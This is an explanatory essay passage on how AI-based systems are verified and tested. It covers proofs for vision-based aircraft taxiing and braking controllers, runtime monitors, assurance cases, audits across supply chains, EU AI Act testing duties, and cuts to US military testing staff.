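Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around the camera problem by replacing the camera with another neural network. They trained this generator to draw the runway as it would look from any given position and heading, and connected it to a small network that does the same job as TaxiNet. The proof then had four steps:

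1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128, or 16,384, cells.
2. For each cell, calculate bounds on the steering angles that the network could choose, for every picture the generator could draw there.
3. Find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark a cell as safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Unlike a set of test runs, the proof covers every possible path from those starting points. The method reached no conclusion for cases where the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards.

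The proof assumes that the aircraft moves at exactly 5 metres a second and follows two simple equations of motion. The pictures are 8 by 16 grey pixels and imitate a flight simulator's view of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers also excluded the extremes of the generator's settings, where it often produced pictures with odd flaws. Most importantly, the guarantee holds only for pictures the generator can produce. The researchers measured how closely it could match the simulator's pictures, but left other weather and times of day for later work.

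Searching for failures can cover more varied scenery, but it can't prove that no failures remain. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for conditions in a flight simulator that made Boeing's system fail, and used them to retrain its network. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, describes a study in which the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. Clouds and shadows misled the system, and 14% of runs still failed.

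### Advances in 2025 and 2026

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) counted how often the TaxiNet network gave each answer for each true position, and put those frequencies into a model of the controller and the aircraft. They did this separately for bright and dark pictures. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures and 53.87% of dark ones.

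| Pictures behind the estimate | Worst-case chance of straying too far from the centreline |
|---|---|
| Bright | 3.0% |
| Dark | 55.1% |
| Both, pooled | 30.7% |

These figures cover 40 time steps and an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time. The pooled figure greatly overstates the risk on a bright day and greatly understates it on a dark one. In a second case study, the upper bound on a simulated racing car's chance of failing was 6.9% over four right-hand bends in a row and 33.8% over four left-hand bends. A contract for that car could reasonably allow only clockwise circuits.

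Another approach bounds the network's errors statistically, then proves that the rest of the system can cope with errors of that size. If a tester records the largest error in each of 99 runs, the largest error in a new run under the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of being no bigger than the 95th smallest on record. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) calculated separate bounds for different states of the system because, for example, camera images may blur at high speed. Their method predicted a much narrower range of movement than one whose bounds vary only with time. They tested it on a simple hill-climbing problem and a one-tenth-scale racing car.

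The most complete recent proof is for emergency braking. In a standard benchmark, a simulated car with a camera approaches a stationary obstacle, and the task is to determine, for each of 10,000 small ranges of distance and speed, whether the car always stops in time. The best earlier method left 38% of the ranges undecided. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 safe and found at least one crash in each of the other 3,464. They also decided over 80% of a colour version of the benchmark that nobody had solved before.

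For the colour version, they built a generator whose settings stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so they can state which conditions a proof covers. The generator still imitates simulated pictures, and no proof connects those pictures to a real camera. They also used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's. A network of the original type and size estimated distances with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one. But in about ten hours on one graphics processor, the method could prove only 10 ranges safe with the larger network, compared with 120 for the simpler one. The larger network would rank higher on a leaderboard, but a manufacturer that needs a proof might choose the simpler one.

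A few components are simple enough to check completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running a network on every possible input, comparing each output with an exact specification, and storing a correction for every mistake. This requires a manageable number of inputs and a rule that gives the right answer for each. Even an image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values, which is too many to check.

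### Making a simpler part carry the proof

Engineers who can't prove that a network is always right may still be able to prove that its mistakes won't cause an accident. Runtime assurance, which protected the X-62A's pilots, is meant to make this possible. The safety argument then depends on a monitor, a switch and a simple backup, whatever the network does.

In the car, the backup could be full braking. If it takes 0.4 seconds to act, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to slow, so on a dry road the monitor must trigger it when the pedestrian is 24.75 metres away. Engineers can check that rule completely. They still have to show that the brakes work, and that the monitor gets accurate measurements of distance, speed and grip without relying on the same camera and detector.

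On a wet road, the monitor would have to act at 38.1 metres. If it used the dry-road distance instead, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h. Always using the wet-road distance would be safe on both surfaces, but the car would often brake hard on dry roads when the planner could have slowed it gently.

Some monitors check the network instead, which makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a check on TaxiNet's internal activity rejected pictures on which the network was likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1% of pictures, and on those the network's heading accuracy was 76%, up from 70%. The aircraft takes another picture after a rejection and goes into a safe mode after too many in a row. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, but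 a long shadow could easily cause all three.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that corrects the network's estimate instead of switching the network off. The method relies on a *perception contract*, which gives a range of estimates for each true situation. The range has to be wide enough to include the network's real errors, but narrow enough that the car stays safe with any estimate in it. While driving, the software works out which situations could have produced the current estimate, and acts as if the riskiest were true. The researchers tested this on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected car was unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe, and in the corrected scenarios the car took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to errors outside the range that the method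 had learned to expect.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for the part of the case that concerns a learned component. For the pedestrian detector, its six stages would go roughly like this:

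1. Take the safety requirements that the analysis of the car has given the detector, and the conditions in which the car will drive.
2. Turn them into something measurable, such as a report within ten frames for pedestrians up to 40 metres away.
3. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions.
4. Record how the developers trained the model and why they chose it.
5. Test the model against the requirements with data kept back from the developers.
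6. Install it in the car, test it there, and check that the assumptions hold in use.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that this produces 34 items of evidence. That is a lot of work for one component, but much of the evidence records decisions a careful developer makes anyway.

The argument for the car needs more than the detector's results:

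| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian within ten frames | Tests of the detector on video |
| Ten frames is soon enough | The braking calculation, closed-loop simulation and track tests |
| The car relies on that figure only on dry roads and at up to 15 m/s | Tests of the grip sensor and speed limiter, and monitoring in use |
| The analysis has covered the other ways to hit a pedestrian | The STPA records, a review by outsiders and reports of incidents |

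A benchmark score could support only the first claim. If the second is false, the detector can pass all its tests while the car still hits people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) also points out that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness, so a requirement for the tracker to keep old positions would have to come from elsewhere in the case.

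### What the analysis can miss

A component can meet all its requirements and still fail if the analysis behind them was incomplete. If Uber's hazard analysis had left out pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as its software designers did, the software could have met every requirement and still failed in Tempe. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for describing how losses could happen, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. This structure should help reviewers find overlooked combinations of elements already in the analysts' diagram, but it should help less with elements missing from the diagram.

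Parts can also affect each other in ways that their contracts don't mention. The spacecraft's legs shook its touchdown sensor, and the two radars in the Tempe car used the same frequencies. A contract about the messages between a detector and a planner would cover neither. Testers still need to check the complete system for such interactions, even if every component meets its contract.

Assumptions can also fail in use. Some are easy to enforce, for example by having the car measure the road's grip or by not using TaxiNet in the dark. Others are hard even to check, such as the assumption that new pictures resemble the test set. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the US military, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) warn that testers can't infer how a black-box system will behave in situations they haven't tested. They suggest putting a system's least risky ability into service first,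 under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. That would provide realistic data cheaply, but it would test the riskier abilities only in open loop.

*Safe AI* (2022) proposes deriving a perception component's requirements from those of the whole system, but says the idea still needs testing on challenging real systems. Much of the evidence since then comes from simulators and model cars.

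General-purpose language models are harder still, because they have no fixed job from which to derive a specification. The same model may answer a question about refunds and then write a program. A developer can still write exact requirements for some parts of a product. If the shop's assistant must never pay out more than £100 without a manager's approval, the harness can enforce that limit whatever the model writes, which is a form of runtime assurance. But "never mislead a customer about the refund policy" covers too many possible conversations for the shop to test more than a sample, and people may disagree about which answers are misleading.

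## Who is able and obliged to test the whole system?

To test a component in its system, somebody needs access to the system and has to know what could go wrong in it. Often no single organisation has both. Suppose a software firm builds the shop's customer-service assistant on another company's language model, and the shop then runs it:

| | Knows | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | How it trained the model, and how the model scored | What each product built on the model does |
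| Software firm (the *integrator*) | The instructions, tools and payment limits it added | The training data, or what changed in the latest version |
| Shop (the operator) | Which customers got the wrong refund | Whether the model, the document search or the payment tool caused it |
| Outside tester | How to test such products | Any of this, unless somebody grants access |

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) notes that a few companies supply models that other firms build into millions of systems, far more than any developer could test. Integrators also depend on their suppliers. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could check.

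Operators and developers may also judge a system's behaviour differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the defence researcher Josh Wallin said that when DARPA's dogfighting AI moved to a real aircraft, many of the novel moves that had excited people in simulation led the test pilots to switch it off.

### What audits of integration examine

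Davis and colleagues looked for AI audits that go beyond the model to how the parts of a system fit together. They started from 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in late 2024, and kept 58. The audits examined three kinds of connection:

- between parts of one system, such as whether patient records arrive at a diagnostic model in the right format
- between a system and its surroundings, such as how doctors use its advice when deciding whom to treat first
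- between AI systems, such as how one model's summaries of patient records affect another model's predictions

Few audits followed a problem from one company's model into another company's product. Under 30% of the works dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and those usually assessed the model and the product separately.

Many of the works also relied on model scores. Technical performance was a concern in 69% of them, but only 10.3% assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and 6.9% assessed whether anyone had clear authority over decisions. One audit of skin cancer recognition systems reported only measures of the model, such as the share of cancers it detected. Nearly two-thirds of the works proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search favoured academic publications, so it may have missed companies' own tests.

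Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. It comes from *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), which Davis and Moon co-wrote and which covers 791 measures from 257 papers. Some of the measures that target the model also examine other parts of the system, because one measure could count towards several parts. The study's counts imply about 22 full-system measures, and 15 of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use. Only about 1% of the measures therefore assess a full system for anything else.

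These figures cover measures of ethical principles, nearly half of them about fairness, rather than AI testing in general. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, drew on papers from 2011 to 2023 and left out measures for machines such as self-driving cars. The collection covers what researchers published, which may differ from what companies do. More worryingly, the study found no paper in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.

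### What the EU requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose *models*, which can do many tasks and which firms can build into products, from *systems*, which people use. Its main testing duties for systems apply to those it classes as *high-risk*, which include software for hiring or border control and some AI in regulated products.

| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
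| Developer of a general-purpose model | Give integrators documentation about the model | August 2025 |
| Developer of one of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Provider of a stand-alone high-risk system | Test the system before sale, against thresholds set in advance | 2 December 2027 |
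| Provider of high-risk AI in a regulated product | The same, alongside the product's own approval | 2 August 2028 |
| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | Monitor it and tell the provider about risks | Same date as the system |

The two later dates come from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists both dates. Before the amendments, all the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, gives late technical standards and late national arrangements as reasons. For now, the Act requires tests of the most capable models but not of the high-risk systems that firms build from them, although other product laws may require tests of those systems.

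The shop's assistant would probably never count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to test it as a whole. Davis and colleagues cite research that found only two duties aimed directly at general-purpose systems: labelling their output as artificial and cooperating with the authorities. They also say the Act doesn't make clear how much an integrator can change a model before the integrator takes on further legal duties.

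They go too far in complaining that no rules specify how information should travel down the supply chain. The Act requires model developers to document their models for integrators, and requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. But developers of most open models are exempt from the documentation duty, and the duty on suppliers has been postponed.

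To avoid duplication, the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products where product law already protects people equally well. The amendments go further for machinery, moving it to a part of the Act where the technical obligations no longer apply directly, according to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body. This leaves machinery more to its own law, which could help system testing because that law concerns the whole machine, but only if its rules deal adequately with AI.

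The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify. But a component can endanger people through its effect on other components, whatever its provider intended.

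### How aviation approves a whole aircraft

Aviation has audited how parts fit together since the 1960s, and these audits are now mandatory for all aircraft. Davis and colleagues identify three conditions for such audits, but the 58 works on AI they examined mostly don't meet them.

| In aviation | In the works on AI |
|---|---|
| The auditor is independent and external | Over half don't specify an auditor's role, and nearly three-quarters use an internal approach |
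| The audit follows a standard or certification scheme | Fewer than 5% refer to an established one |
| Testers look for system-level faults with system-level tests | All look beyond the model, because the reviewers excluded works that didn't |

Under the last condition, a supplier's test of a sensor can't show that an aircraft lands safely after the sensor fails. Medical-device makers likewise audit their suppliers to check that the components they buy work properly in the finished device.

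These rules don't guarantee safety. Boeing's 737 MAX went through aviation's approval process before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues cite analyses that blame the crashes partly on inadequately reviewed changes to the control software. Aviation still had an advantage over most AI products, because regulators could ground the entire fleet until Boeing had fixed the faults. A shop that finds a fault in its assistant can switch it off, but has no power over other products built on the same model.

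### Who tests AI for the US military

The AI Act doesn't cover military AI. In the United States, the National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and deploying AI. The Air Force had focused on vision and language algorithms and had not yet fully addressed system-level testing. Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change this across the department.

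The way the Air Force acquired AI made matters worse. Project Maven, which led to the software that Central Command used before the Minab strike, was one of the few examples the National Academies knew of. The Air Force added it, outside the normal acquisition process, to a larger intelligence system already in service. The committee recommended including AI tests in the test plan of the weapon that carries the AI, and giving one senior official authority over them. The Pentagon's 2024 manual and test frameworks have since supplied some of the missing guidance, but they don't provide staff.

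The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, known as DOT&E, which oversees operational tests of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times (2025). *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days.

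*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. (Scanlon gives a higher starting figure of 126.) The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The number of programmes per civilian position still rose, from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 with 45 positions.

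The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

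GAO's evidence is about the capacity to find faults. It doesn't show that the cuts caused any particular weapon to fail. Several factors contributed to the shorter list of programmes.

### The case for speed

In his order, Hegseth said the office did redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and projected savings of $300 million a year. He later explained the wider policy in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By this reasoning, it can be safer to give troops a less thoroughly tested weapon now than to leave them with an old one.

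The argument is sound in some cases. Suppose a new air defence system would save two lives a month, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would lead to 50 deaths before anyone found it. A test that reliably finds the fault saves five lives on average. If the test takes six months, the delay leads to 12 deaths, so it is better to field the system at once. If the test takes one month, the delay leads to two deaths, so it is better to test first. The case for speed is therefore also a case for faster tests, which need capable testers. The 10% is also hard to estimate without any testing.

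AI is another reason to test quickly. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, said at the same event as Wallin that updates may soon come within hours or days, and that a model without them will become outdated, especially in a war. He suggested training people to test updates within combat units, instead of always sending the updates back to a central facility. He also warned that rushing AI into service to beat China is risky. Wallin was worried about delay too, and pointed out that software for personnel records doesn't need the same tests as a weapon.

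Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed should have gone sooner, but they object that it has not built up its ability to evaluate AI at the same pace. A new board can waive testing rules that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

A separate GAO report recommends involving testers earlier, testing in repeated short rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Changes like these could make testing faster without skipping tests of the complete system.

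### What would close the gaps

Outside testers could carry out most of Singapore's procedure on the shop's assistant if they had a working copy of the product and its logs, even without the model's internal parameters. Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets. Davis and colleagues reply that other industries have secrets too, and that an international audit programme for medical devices gives regulators full access to the systems under audit. Giving an appointed auditor confidential access seems a reasonable compromise. Davis and colleagues also note that existing European rights of access to data are hard to use in practice, so the auditor's access would need to be enforced.

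Requiring suppliers to pass test evidence down the supply chain would help only if the evidence is relevant to the buyer's system. An average score would have misled the buyer choosing between detectors A and B, who needed to know how many frames in a row each one missed. Suppliers can't anticipate every such need, so buyers should be able to request specific results. Suppliers should also tell buyers about every change to the model so they know when to repeat their tests.

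Shared incident reports could reveal faults that are too rare for one operator to recognise. Suppose 50 shops use the same assistant, each has 400 conversations a month, and a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. One shop would see it about once every two years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the shops would see it about twice a month. But the reports need to include the model version and the tools in use, or nobody will be able to find the common cause. Like monitoring after release, incident reports add to testing but can't replace it.

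Making one body responsible for the whole system works best when one company sells a finished product, because that company can choose its suppliers, demand evidence from them and delay the sale. A small integrator may have little control over the model it buys, so making it responsible without giving it access would be unfair. A public overseer needs staff and a clear mandate. GAO asks whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that DOT&E oversees fast-track programmes, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the recent amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

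A single responsible body is hardest to create for a system of systems, because the parts have different owners. The official the National Academies proposed would have authority over the Air Force's radars, but not over the army's drones or the civilian agency's command post. The three owners would have to agree on a joint tester and give it the authority to keep an unsafe system off the network.
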